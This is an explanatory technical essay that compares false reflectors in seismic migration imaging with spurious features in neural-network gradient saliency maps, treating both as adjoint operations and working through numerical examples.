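# False reflectors in seismic imaging and spurious features in neural-network saliency maps

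## How seismic images and saliency maps are made

Seismic imaging turns echoes into pictures of the rocks underground. A crew sends a pulse of sound into the ground, instruments at the surface record the echoes, and a computer works out where each echo came from. Oil and gas companies use these pictures to choose drilling sites, and geologists use them to study earthquake faults. A saliency map shows how strongly a neural network's output, such as its score for "dog", depends on each pixel of the input photograph.

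Seismic imaging and saliency mapping are largely unrelated fields, but their computations are similar. Both trace an output backwards through a model to the places that may have produced it. Seismic imaging traces recorded echoes through a model of the ground, and saliency mapping traces a neural network's score through the network itself. Seismic images contain false reflectors, which are layers drawn where no rock boundary exists, and saliency maps sometimes highlight meaningless pixels.

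### From shot to seismic image

A seismic survey consists of many shots, and in each one a source sends a wave into the ground. At sea the source is usually an airgun, which releases compressed air; on land it is often a machine that shakes the ground through a range of frequencies. The wave travels down, and part of it returns from each reflector, a boundary where the wave's speed or the rock's density changes sharply. The recording of one shot at one receiver is a trace, so 1,000 shots, each recorded by 500 receivers, yield half a million traces.

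A trace contains arrival times and no depths. Suppose a source and a receiver stand at the same spot above a flat reflector at depth $h$, in rock with wave speed $v$. The echo arrives after $t_0 = 2h/v$. Traces of this kind, plotted side by side with time running downwards, already form a crude picture, which geophysicists call a zero-offset section. In a real survey most receivers stand some way off from the source. At a distance $x$ the path is longer and the echo arrives at

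$$t(x) = \sqrt{t_0^2 + x^2/v^2}.$$

If the wave speed is 2,500 m/s and the reflector is 1,250 m deep, $t_0$ is one second, and a receiver one kilometre from the source records the echo 0.077 seconds after that. To remove this delay, processors sort the traces into gathers, which are sets that share the same midpoint between source and receiver, and shift each trace by its predicted delay. They then add up the traces in each gather, a step called stacking. The number of traces in the sum is the fold. Shearer explains in *Reflection seismology* that stacking $n$ traces with random noise improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a fold of 64 improves it by a factor of eight. Stacking also tends to cancel waves that run along the surface, because they do not follow the predicted delays.

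The stack still puts every echo straight below its midpoint, which is correct only for flat layers. According to *Migration*, a UBC course page, the sine of a layer's true slope equals the tangent of its slope on the section, so a layer that appears to dip at 30 degrees really dips at about 35. A trough appears as a bow tie. Where a reflector stops abruptly, its end scatters the wave and adds a curved tail to the section, and Shearer warns that an interpreter could mistake the tail for a dipping, curved reflector. The tail is a false reflector, meaning a coherent event in a seismic image with no real boundary at that place.

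Migration moves the echoes to where they belong. It treats every point underground as a small scatterer. A scatterer at depth $h$ below surface position $x_0$ returns an echo to position $x$ after the wave has travelled down and back along the slanted line between them. With $\tau = 2h/v$ for the time straight down and back, the arrival time is

$$t = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{4(x-x_0)^2}{v^2}},$$

a hyperbola whose top lies directly above the scatterer. The oldest computer method of migration, which Yilmaz, in *Diffraction summation*, describes, reads this formula in reverse. To find the image at the point $(x_0, \tau)$, add up the data $d$ along the hyperbola that a scatterer at that point would have produced:

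$$I(x_0,\tau) = \sum_x d\!\left(x,\ \sqrt{\tau^2 + 4(x-x_0)^2/v^2}\right).$$

The image at a point is the sum of the data along the predicted arrival times. For the point one second down in the earlier example, this means adding the sample at 1.077 seconds from the trace 500 m away, the sample at 1.281 seconds from the trace a kilometre away, and so on for the other traces. If there is a scatterer at the point, the samples all come from the same pulse and add up to a large value. Otherwise the samples are unrelated and mostly cancel, but what remains causes many false reflectors. Kirchhoff migration, the standard refinement, adds weights for angle and distance and a filter that corrects the shape of the pulse (Yilmaz, *Kirchhoff summation*).

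The formula includes the speed $v$, so migration requires a velocity model, an assumed map of wave speed underground. If the model uses 2,750 m/s where the true speed is 2,500 m/s, the sum samples the trace a kilometre away 0.044 seconds too early, which can be a whole cycle of the wave. Borehole measurements give the best velocities. Without them, processors have to estimate the speeds from the same echoes they want to migrate.

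Another way to compute the sum is to spread each sample over all the image points that could have produced it, instead of collecting samples for each image point. At constant speed, those points form a semicircle around the place of recording. Each echo therefore produces an arc, and a real reflector appears only where arcs from many traces overlap. Where too few overlap, the arcs themselves remain in the image. Geophysicists call these arcs smiles, and Yilmaz notes in *Further aspects of migration in practice* that random noise produces them too.

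Processors can also migrate before stacking. The predicted time is the travel time from source to image point plus the time from image point to receiver. This takes much more computing but doesn't assume flat layers. Reverse time migration (RTM) doesn't use arrival-time curves. Maffezzoli's *Salt Segmentation of Geophysical Images through Explainable CNNs* describes how RTM simulates the wave from the source down through the velocity model, runs the recorded traces backwards in time from the receivers through the same model, and places a reflector where the downgoing and upgoing waves coincide.

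*浅谈地震剖面的假象识别* (Zhou, Zou and Li, 2021) traces artifacts in seismic sections to three causes: signals misidentified during processing; imaging distortions due to poor coverage, a narrow frequency band or the method's assumptions; and errors in the velocity model.

### From class score to saliency map

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a list of numbers $x$, and returns a score for each class it has learned. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple function, very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, most of the sums come from applying a small filter at every position in the image. The final score for class $c$, written $S_c(x)$, is called the logit. The softmax then converts the logits into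 probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of many example images, after which the weights stay fixed.

The gradient saliency map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from the easy case. If the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

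$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels if there are several. One backward pass from the score to the pixels computes $w$ for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit rather than the probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, a reason they give in their related experiments on generating typical images of a class.

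The gradient measures only how the score would respond to a very small change in a pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can mislead, using a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives no importance to the network's only input. Problems like this have led to a family of attribution maps, which assign each input a share in the output or an influence on it. Five matter most for the comparison with seismic imaging.

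Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. This follows the linear model, where an input's contribution to the score is its weight times its value. A black pixel has the value zero, so its attribution is zero whatever its gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ (the baseline, often a black image) to $x$, then multiplies each pixel's average by $x_i - x'_i$. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$.

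SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* repeats the inventors' recommendation to use about 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative value in the backward signal to zero, so the values that reach the pixels are generally no longer the gradient of the score.

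Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient over each of that layer's grids of filter responses, and adds the grids together, weighted by these averages. It then sets negative values in the sum to zero and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.

These methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap has meaning only together with the choices behind it. A migrated seismic section depends on its velocity model in much the same way.

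### Three meanings of "spurious"

*Saliency Maps* gives an example in which VGG-16, a widely used network, classifies a photograph of a dog next to a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35 per cent. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may rely on the book. The chapter leaves the question open because nobody has the correct explanation to compare the maps with. Sundararajan and colleagues also could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving network, or from the side effects of altering the image for the test.

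People call the highlighted book "spurious" in either case, and the word covers at least three situations.

When a saliency map highlights a book in an image, the highlight may be a method artifact, a feature that comes from how the map is computed and not from anything the network learned. In that case, the network's score does not depend on the book, and the map is wrong.

An input highlighted in a saliency map may be a suppressor variable. Suppose one input is $x_1 = s + n$, a signal plus noise, and another is $x_2 = n$, the same noise alone, which is unrelated to the signal. A network trained to output $s$ does best by computing $x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is then $+1$ for the first input and $-1$ for the second, although the second contains no information about $s$ on its own. The map is correct, because the network could not compute $s$ without $x_2$, but a reader would be wrong to conclude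 that $x_2$ indicates the target.

Or the network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in the training images for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. If every greyhound in the training set had appeared beside a book, the network would have learned to treat books as evidence for greyhounds. Here too the map is correct, and the defect is in the network and its training data.

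A seismic image depicts rock, and a false reflector is a feature of the image that doesn't match the rock. A saliency map depicts a network, so only a method artifact, a feature of the map that doesn't match the network, corresponds to a false reflector. Unwanted features that the network does use, such as suppressor variables and shortcuts, are more like real rock layers.

### Fault detection: a picture of a picture

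The difference matters in practice when the network's input is a seismic image. A fault is a fracture along which the rocks on either side have slipped past each other. On a migrated section it usually appears as a line of breaks, where reflectors end and resume at another level. Interpreters used to trace these lines by hand, and networks now do part of this tracing.

Imaging can produce very similar breaks without any fault. Marfurt and Alves, in *Pitfalls and limitations in seismic attribute interpretation of tectonic features*, describe a case from the Browse Basin off northwest Australia, where isolated bodies of carbonate rock lie among slower sediments. Waves cross the carbonate quickly, so echoes from below it arrive early, and migration that doesn't correct for the difference in speed places the deeper layers too high. If the carbonate is 200 m thick and has a speed of 4,000 m/s,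 against 3,000 m/s around it, the echoes arrive 0.033 seconds early and a flat layer underneath appears to rise by 50 m. The layer appears to step back down at the edges of the carbonate, and the step resembles a fault. Marfurt and Alves studied seismic attributes, which are fixed formulas that measure, for instance, how closely neighbouring traces agree, and are unrelated to attribution maps. They also discuss similar steps below salt in the North Sea, where they write that the attributes "accurately represent the seismic data, but not the true geology".

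Poor resolution can also create false features. Tremblay and Sarmiento Ibanez (2025), in *Highlighting seismic interpretation pitfalls using a zero-offset model in complex geologic settings*, had to determine whether the faults on a low-resolution dataset were real before two wells went ahead. They built synthetic sections from a model of the structure, varying the thickness, spacing and fluid content of the beds. Interference between echoes from neighbouring layers produced fault-like patterns. This removes much of the reason to believe in the faults on the real section, though it does not prove that they are false.

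If a network trained to find faults gives a high fault score at such a step, a gradient map of that score highlights the step. The map correctly shows that the break in the reflectors raised the score, but reading it as evidence of a fault in the rock would be a mistake. A better velocity model would help by removing the step from the section, while a better attribution method would only highlight the step more faithfully.

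All three meanings of "spurious" can occur in this setting. A regular grid of bright pixels in the map is a method artifact if the score does not depend on those pixels. The layout of shots and receivers leaves striping on a section, and this striping acts as a suppressor variable if the network measures it and subtracts it from the place where it looks for faults. A network trained on the Browse Basin survey could also learn a shortcut. Some of the carbonate bodies there stand at the edge of the continental shelf, where large real faults run, so the network might learn that such steps occur with faults and apply that rule in a basin where they do not.

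Neural networks don't always mistake imaging artifacts for faults. The conference abstract *Comparison of Deep Learning Fault Interpretation From Seismic Data* reports a network that distinguished faults from similar-looking artifacts, but this result may not hold for other networks and surveys. Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, compared eight network designs on three datasets in more than 200 set-ups. When they retrained a network on a dissimilar dataset, its overlap with the labelled faults in the original dataset fell by up to 75 per cent. The labels can also be wrong, because they come from interpreters, who often disagree. If an interpreter mistakes a velocity step for a fault, the network learns from that mistake.

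In salt imaging, such a mistake can even feed back into the seismic image. Because salt has a very different wave speed from the rocks around it, processors migrate the data three times, according to Maffezzoli. They first migrate without salt in the velocity model and mark the top of the salt on the image, then fill in the salt velocity below it, migrate again, mark the bottom, and migrate a third time. If a network does the marking and mistakes an artifact for the edge of the salt, the error enters the velocity model, and the next migration misplaces everything underneath.

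It is an open question whether migration and attribution go wrong for the same reasons. Seismic processors know that false reflectors can come from too few shots, coarse sampling, a wrong velocity model, or stacking misaligned traces. Each cause has a plausible counterpart in attribution. For example, pooling may correspond to coarse sampling, and the baseline to the velocity model. Checks that geophysicists have used for decades might expose method artifacts in saliency maps where the counterparts share the same mathematics, but would give false confidence in the maps where only the terms are similar.

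Published work connects the two computations. The *diffraction stack* entry in SLB's oilfield glossary describes every kind of migration as "backpropagation" of the recorded waves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive Kirchhoff migration as the adjoint (the transpose) of the operator that predicts the data, and the same kind of operator carries gradients back through a network. *Neural-networks for geophysicists and their application to seismic data interpretation* (2019) treats a network as a forward problem and its training as an inverse problem, the same framing geophysicists use for the ground. *Learning the geometry of wave-based imaging* (2020) comes closest to showing a shared artifact. It trained a network to image reflectors from the echoes of a single shot without a velocity model, and on some inputs unlike its training data the network produced migration smiles. These appeared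 in the network's output rather than in an attribution map, which shows what the output depended on. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the causes of false reflectors also produce false features in attribution maps.

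## Backpropagation and migration as the same operation

Backpropagation and migration both apply an adjoint, the transpose of the matrix that represents a linear operator. In *Basic Earth Imaging*, a textbook on migration, Claerbout (2010) describes the relation between an operator and its adjoint as pulling and spraying. The operator pulls several inputs together into one output, and the adjoint sprays that output back over the same inputs with the same weights.

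A running sum turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1,\ x_1+x_2)$, accumulating from the front of the list. Its adjoint turns $(y_1, y_2)$ into $(y_1+y_2,\ y_2)$, accumulating from the back. The adjoint of any chain of steps applies each step's adjoint in the opposite order, because $(AB)^\top = B^\top A^\top$. This is why a backward pass begins at the last layer of a network and why reverse time migration begins with the last sample of each trace.

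An adjoint maps an operator's outputs back to its input space without undoing the operator. Claerbout's example is binning, which assigns readings from scattered locations to the cells of a regular grid. If two readings of 10 fall into one cell, the adjoint puts 20 there. The inverse also divides by the number of readings and gets 10.

### A wave simulation as a layered network

A computer simulates a wave in small time steps. Richardson (2018), in *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques*, writes one step, for a wave travelling along a line, as

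$$u_t = c^2\Delta t^2\,(D\,u_{t-1} - f_{t-1}) + 2u_{t-1} - u_{t-2}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the wavefield at every grid point at step $t$, $c$ is the wave speed at each point, $f$ is the source and $\Delta t$ is the length of each step. The matrix $D$ takes the second derivative in space, which amounts to sliding a small filter along the grid. Richardson computed this derivative with the convolution routine that deep-learning software provides for images.

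Each step of the wave simulation computes weighted sums of the previous step's numbers, as a network layer does. Every step uses the same weights, the wave speeds, so the simulation is a recurrent neural network. It has no ReLU or other nonlinear function between layers, and a simulation of several thousand steps has several thousand layers.

The gradient comes out most clearly in the notation of Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Seismic Inversion with Automatic Differentiation*. Put the two latest wavefields into one vector $U_k$. The step becomes

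$$U_k = A(\theta)\,U_{k-1} + F_{k-1},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the wave speeds and $F$ for the source. Suppose the aim is to find wave speeds that reproduce a recording. The misfit between simulation and recording is

$$\Phi = \tfrac12 \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert U_k - U_k^{\mathrm{obs}} \rVert^2 .$$

Deep-learning software finds the gradient of $\Phi$ by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the general name for backpropagation. Let $\lambda_k$ be the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $U_k$, including the effect of $U_k$ on all later steps. At the last step there is no later effect, so $\lambda_n = U_n - U_n^{\mathrm{obs}}$. For every earlier step the chain rule gives

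$$\lambda_{k-1} = A^\top \lambda_k + (U_{k-1} - U_{k-1}^{\mathrm{obs}}),$$

and the gradient for the wave speeds is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k^\top\, \frac{\partial A}{\partial \theta}\, U_{k-1}.$$

Geophysicists derive the gradient with the adjoint-state method. They treat each time step as a constraint on the wavefield, attach an unknown multiplier to each constraint, and set the derivatives of the whole expression to zero. Zhu and colleagues show that the multipliers start from the same final value and follow the same backward recursion as the $\lambda_k$ above, so the two methods give the same gradient. The multipliers form a second wavefield, which travels backwards in time. Its source is the mismatch between simulation and recording, which enters at the receivers.

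The two methods also agree in practice. Richardson computed the gradient for a random one-dimensional model by automatic differentiation, by a hand-coded adjoint and by changing the wave speed at one point at a time. The three curves were similar, though the adjoint values were slightly high, which Richardson attributes to numerical inaccuracy. *The connection between the adjoint method in FWI and the backpropagation* is an online notebook about full-waveform inversion (FWI), which fits a velocity model to whole recordings. It uses PyTorch, a deep-learning package, to reproduce a sensitivity map that seismologists had published in 2005 using the adjoint method. According to the notebook, the two gradients become identical as the time step shrinks. At a finite step, they can differ slightly if the programmer derives the adjoint from the continuous wave equation before dividing it into time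 steps.

That difference disappears when the adjoint comes from the time-stepping code itself. Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Non-intrusive Differentiation of High-Performance Seismic Solvers*, compared full automatic differentiation with an adjoint of this kind on a standard synthetic model with 40 shots. In six set-ups at single precision, the gradients differed by at most 1.4 parts in a million. The coded adjoint was 2.4 to 4.6 times as fast, mainly because automatic differentiation has to record and retrace every operation.

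Because the chain rule applies to both, a single backward pass can run through a neural network and a model of the subsurface. In *Foundation Model-Assisted Full Waveform Inversion* (2026), a trained network converts simulated and recorded traces into features, and the misfit measures how much their features differ. Backpropagation carries the mismatch through the network to the simulated traces, and the adjoint wave equation then carries it into the subsurface model.

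### Gradients for the medium and for the input

A chain of layers has one gradient for its input and another for its parameters, and only the input gradient is a saliency map. Suppose two layers both multiply by $a = 3$, so an input of 1 becomes 3 and then 9. If the observed output is 8, the misfit is $\tfrac12(9-8)^2$. The backward signal is 1 at the output, 3 between the layers and 9 at the input, so the input gradient is 9. The gradient for $a$ is the sum over both layers of the incoming value times the backward signal at the layer's output, which gives $3\times1 + 1\times3 = 6$.

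RTM as the oil industry mostly practises it, on unstacked data, gives a gradient of the second sort. Engquist and Yang (2018), in *Seismic Imaging and Optimal Transport*, set the two formulas side by side. The RTM image at a point $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\text{shots}} \int_0^T u(\mathbf{x},t)\, v(\mathbf{x},t)\, dt,$$

with $u$ the wave from the source and $v$ the wave that the recorded traces produce when they run backwards. The gradient of the misfit with respect to the medium, for one shot, is

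$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial m(\mathbf{x})} = -\int_0^T \ddot{u}\, v\; dt.$$

Here $m$ stands for $1/c^2$, and the two dots mark the second derivative in time. Apart from the sign and that derivative, the formulas differ in the signal sent back from the receivers, which is the recorded data in RTM and the mismatch in the gradient. The difference is small if the velocity model is so smooth that it predicts no reflections, because the mismatch then consists of the recorded reflections with their sign reversed. Both formulas multiply a forward signal by a backward signal at each point, as backpropagation does for a network's weights. An RTM image therefore corresponds to a picture of how a network's weights should change.

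Computing a saliency map means differentiating a network's output with respect to its input, with the weights held fixed. The seismic counterpart has to hold the wave speeds fixed and differentiate with respect to whatever starts the wave. Zhu and colleagues mention such a case in earthquake seismology, where one way to locate an earthquake is to send the recorded shaking back into the ground and look for where it focuses. They note that the focused wavefield equals the first gradient in an adjoint-state search for the source. An old simplification extends this approach to reflection surveys, even though their source is a known airgun.

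### Exploding reflectors

In the exploding-reflector model, every reflector in the ground explodes at time zero, each point with a strength equal to its reflectivity. The waves travel up to the surface, where receivers record them. Yilmaz explains in *Exploding reflectors* that this imaginary experiment gives largely the same section as a real survey with source and receiver at the same spot, if the waves travel at half their true speed. For example, if waves travel through the rock at 2,000 m/s, a real echo from a reflector 1,000 m down takes one second to go down and back. The exploding reflector's wave only travels up, so it takes the same time at 1,000 m/s.

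In migration, the unknown is the starting wavefield, which is the picture of the reflectors. Migration finds it by running the wave equation backwards from the recorded section to time zero. *Wavefield Seismic Imaging tutorial* (Sava, 2014) defines the image as the wavefield at that time.

Let $m$ now stand for that starting wavefield. The simulation steps it forward with $A$, and a matrix $C$ picks out the values at the receivers, so the data at step $k$ are $d_k = CA^k m$. Call the whole operation $L$, so that $d = Lm$. Its adjoint is

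$$L^\top d = \sum_{k} (A^\top)^k\, C^\top d_k .$$

A migration program places the last recorded sample at the receivers, takes one step back in time, adds the sample before it, and repeats until time zero. The resulting image, $L^\top d$, is also the negative of a gradient. The misfit $\tfrac12\lVert Lm - d\rVert^2$ has the gradient $L^\top(Lm-d)$, which equals $-L^\top d$ when the starting picture is empty ($m=0$). The migrated image therefore gives the direction of the first gradient-descent correction to that picture.

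In a ReLU classifier the corresponding matrix is the Jacobian $J$, which holds the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel. Near a given photograph it is a product of the layers,

$$J = W_n D_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each $W$ holds one layer's weights and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for every ReLU that is switched on and a zero for every other. The gradient for class $c$ is

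$$J^\top e_c = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top \cdots D_{n-1} W_n^\top e_c,$$

where $e_c$ is a list of zeros with a single one at the chosen class. The saliency map is the absolute value of this vector.

| | Exploding-reflector migration | Gradient saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the forward chain | Reflectors at time zero | Pixels |
| One layer | One time step | Weighted sums, then ReLU |
| Held fixed | Velocity model | Trained weights |
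| Sent back | All recorded traces, $d$ | The number 1 at one class, $e_c$ |
| Result | $L^\top d$ | $J^\top e_c$ |

Geophysicists have pointed out in several publications that backpropagation and the adjoint-state method are the same. Extending this to saliency maps through the exploding-reflector model is an inference from the equations that does not seem to have been published. Higgs (2026) comes close in a University of Reading blog post on weather models, which also have adjoints, by describing gradient saliency as an adjoint-style sensitivity calculation.

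Liu, Chen and Schuster (2019), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network and Sparse Least Squares Migration*, compare migration with a network's forward pass rather than with backpropagation, and their result does not concern saliency maps. They look for the simplest set of reflectors that explains a migrated image, and find that the first round of the search has the form of a convolutional layer, multiplying by a matrix and then setting small values to zero. The filters correspond to point-spread functions, the blurred shapes that migration gives to single points, and the filter responses correspond to the reflectors. They call the pairs "analogous, but not equivalent", since a network learns its filters, whereas migration computes them from the wave equation.

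Yilmaz warns that the exploding-reflector model is inexact where velocity changes strongly from side to side. Claerbout shows that a lens of slower or faster rock can bend a wave so that it travels down along one path and up along another, which the model cannot reproduce. The model also gets the timing of repeated echoes wrong. If the sea floor returns an echo after one second, waves that bounce again between floor and surface arrive after two, three and four seconds, but the model predicts three, five and seven. In the model, only a deeper reflector could produce the real arrival at two seconds. These faults make $L$ a less accurate description of the Earth and can put false reflectors into an image, but they do not affect the algebra that links $L^\top$ to $J^\top$.

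### One spike makes a semicircle

The most important row of the table shows what each method sends back. Migration sends back every sample of every trace, whereas a plain saliency map sends back one number. The seismic equivalent of a plain saliency map is the migration of a section that is blank except for a single spike.

Suppose one station records a spike at one second and all other stations record nothing. At 2,000 m/s the wave has travelled 2,000 m there and back, so the reflecting point lies 1,000 m from the station. The data don't determine its direction, so the adjoint draws every possible position, which gives a semicircle with a radius of 1,000 m. It passes 1,000 m below the station and 800 m below a point 600 m to the side. Claerbout observes that a round mirror centred on the station really would produce such data, because only a station at the centre would receive its own echoes.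 The Earth almost never contains such mirrors, so geologists would call nearly all of the semicircle a false reflector.

Now suppose the ground contains a flat reflector 1,000 m down, with a station every 10 m along the surface. Every station records the spike at one second and contributes a semicircle to the image. Real pulses have positive and negative parts, so suppose also that the spike is a 20-hertz pulse, whose full cycle spans 50 m of depth in the image. Directly below a given station, at 1,000 m, the arcs from all stations within 150 m pass less than 12 m from the reflector. That is under a quarter of a cycle, so about 31 arcs reinforce one another. The arcs that cross at 800 m come from stations about 600 m away, and each lies roughly 7.5 m above or below its neighbour. Seven successive arcs therefore span about a full cycle, and their positive and negative parts cancel. Summing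 the arcs thus produces a flat reflector that no single arc contains.

The cancellation depends on the traces matching. If one trace is twice as strong as the rest, the others can't cancel the excess, and its semicircle stays in the image. Claerbout lists traces that are too strong or too weak among the common causes of semicircles in migrated sections. In *Migration and random noise*, Yilmaz shows a field example in which scattered bursts of amplitude turned into smiles, and warns against assuming that migration weakens noise. Migration organises noise into arcs, which look more like geology than the original noise did.

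A semicircle still correctly shows the sensitivity of one sample. It is one row of the matrix $L$, and it marks every point in the ground where a change in reflectivity would change that sample. Similarly, $J^\top e_c$ is one row of $J$, and it marks every pixel where a small change would alter the score. It is a mistake to read either one as a picture of what did affect the value, because each marks everything that could have affected it.

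I would expect some of the speckle in plain gradient maps to have this origin, but the parallel doesn't prove it.

A network's weights do not follow a wave equation, and the spread of one score over the pixels need not form an arc or any other regular shape.

Saliency maps have no ready equivalent of the additional traces used in migration. Neighbouring stations record the same reflector from different places, so their arcs agree at the reflector and disagree elsewhere. For a photograph of a greyhound, the network's "teapot" and "bicycle" scores are not further recordings of the dog, and backpropagating them as well would not sharpen its outline. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, is a better candidate for an equivalent of migration's sum over traces. The two methods also differ in the values they send back. A silent trace adds nothing to a migrated image,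 but backpropagation from the "greyhound" score always starts with 1, even if the photograph shows a teapot and the score is very low.

### The dot-product test

Programmers rarely write out $L$ or $J$, which would be far too large to store. They write one program that applies the operator and another that applies the adjoint, and a slip in the second can itself put features into an image. Claerbout gives a simple check. For any vectors $x$ and $y$, a correct pair satisfies

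$$y^\top (Fx) = (F^\top y)^\top x .$$

Fill $x$ and $y$ with random numbers, run each program once, and compare the two results.

For the running sum, take $x = (2,3)$ and $y = (4,5)$. The forward program gives $(2,5)$, and its dot product with $y$ is $8+25=33$. The adjoint gives $(9,5)$, and its dot product with $x$ is $18+15=33$, so the pair passes. If the adjoint mistakenly accumulated from the front, it would give $(4,9)$ and a dot product of 35, and the test would fail. A failure proves that the pair is wrong, but Claerbout says that a pass does not prove that the code is right. The two programs could be transposes of each other and still simulate the wrong physics.

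A seismic migration program is not automatically the exact adjoint of its forward-modeling program. Ji (1997), in *Reverse-time migration as the conjugate of forward modeling*, obtained an exact adjoint by writing the whole time-stepping scheme as a matrix and transposing it, and the two-dimensional version, in *2-D time extrapolation and its conjugate*, passed the adjoint test. Liu and Luo, in *Reverse Time Adjoint and Reverse Time Inverse Migration*, distinguish migration by the adjoint from migration that solves the wave equation backwards in time, and note that the name reverse-time migration (RTM) usually refers to the latter. The two are close in simple media, but in rock where the wave speed depends on direction, some widely used wave equations are not their own adjoints, and plain time reversal can then give a wrong image.

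The test carries over to saliency maps with a small change. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon v$ of a random direction $v$ in pixel space to the photograph should change the network's score by about $\varepsilon$ times the dot product of $v$ with the gradient, before its absolute value is taken. Wang and colleagues use a stricter form for seismic gradients, in which halving the step should cut the prediction error to about a quarter. Ordinary backpropagation passes such tests, apart from rounding and the points where a ReLU switches. Guided backpropagation generally fails because its altered backward rule is not the transpose of anything the network computes. A pass guarantees only that the map is the gradient, and even the semicircle that migration produces from a single spike passes.

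### Where the correspondence breaks down

The operator $L$ is linear, so the same $L$ applies to every arrangement of reflectors. The Jacobian $J$, however, depends on the input photograph, because a different photograph switches other ReLUs on and off, which changes the matrices $D$ and so all of $J$. A program can therefore migrate a section without running a forward simulation, but it has to run a network forwards before it can compute a saliency map.

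Migration also benefits from the physics of waves, because a wave run backwards tends to refocus at its starting point. Claerbout finds that applying $L$ and then $L^\top$ often returns the original model apart from a scaling factor, which may vary with place or frequency. Training does not require a classifier to have this property, so passing a score back through the transposed layers need not recover the object that raised it.

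Migration can go wrong in a way that a plain gradient map cannot, because seismic processors have to estimate the velocity model in $L$, whereas the software holds every network weight and so computes $J$ exactly, up to rounding. If the processors use 2,200 m/s instead of 2,000, the spike at one second becomes a semicircle of radius 1,100 m, and every other arc moves too. Engquist and Yang warn that even a small velocity error can make the forward and backward waves meet in the wrong place, which blurs the image or puts a reflector where there is none.

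A seismic image can be checked against the Earth, which exists independently of the computation. A well drilled 600 m from the station will either meet a boundary at 800 m or pass through unbroken rock, and the result does not depend on $L$. A saliency map has no such independent check. We can change a bright pixel and run the network again, but a small change only measures the gradient a second time, and a large change measures something other than the gradient.

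## Blurred reflectors and inputs that only cancel noise

Migration applies an adjoint, which carries echoes back to where they may have come from but does not undo the process that produced them. What it leaves undone appears in the image as false reflectors beside the real ones. Let $m$ list the reflectivity at every point underground, and let $L$ be the operator that turns reflectivity into echoes. The recorded data are

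$$d = Lm + n,$$

where $n$ is noise, including any waves that $L$ does not model. Migrating the data gives

$$L^\top d = L^\top L\,m + L^\top n.$$

The image therefore contains $L^\top L m$ instead of $m$ itself. Geophysicists call the matrix $L^\top L$ the Hessian. Each of its columns is a point-spread function, the shape that a single point underground takes on after modelling and migration.

### One reflector, five events

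A single trace over flat layers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the source sends out a pulse with the three samples $(-0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$, and one reflector of strength 1 returns it. Migration slides a copy of the pulse along the trace and, at each position, multiplies the overlapping samples and adds the products. Where the copy lies exactly over the echo, the sum is $0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5$. One sample to either side it is $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$, and two samples away it is 0.25. The image is

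$$(0.25,\ -1,\ 1.5,\ -1,\ 0.25).$$

Only the middle event is real. The events next to it are two thirds as strong and have the opposite sign, which an interpreter would normally read as a drop in wave speed or density.

With more reflectors, a false event can become the strongest one in the image. If two reflectors of strength 1 lie two samples apart, their point-spread functions overlap and add up to

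$$(0.25,\ -1,\ 1.75,\ -2,\ 1.75,\ -1,\ 0.25).$$

The two real reflectors appear at 1.75, and the largest value, $-2$, lies between them, where there is no boundary at all.

The same operation turns a noise spike of height 1 in the trace into $(-0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$ in the image. Uncorrelated random noise comes out with a correlation of $-2/3$ between neighbouring samples, so it alternates much like the events around a reflector.

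Running the five-event image back through $L$ predicts a trace of $(-0.125,\ 0.75,\ -1.875,\ 2.5,\ -1.875,\ 0.75,\ -0.125)$, but the recorded echo had three samples, so no rescaling makes the two agree. *Block row recursive least squares migration* (2018) also observes that migrated images in general predict the recorded data poorly.

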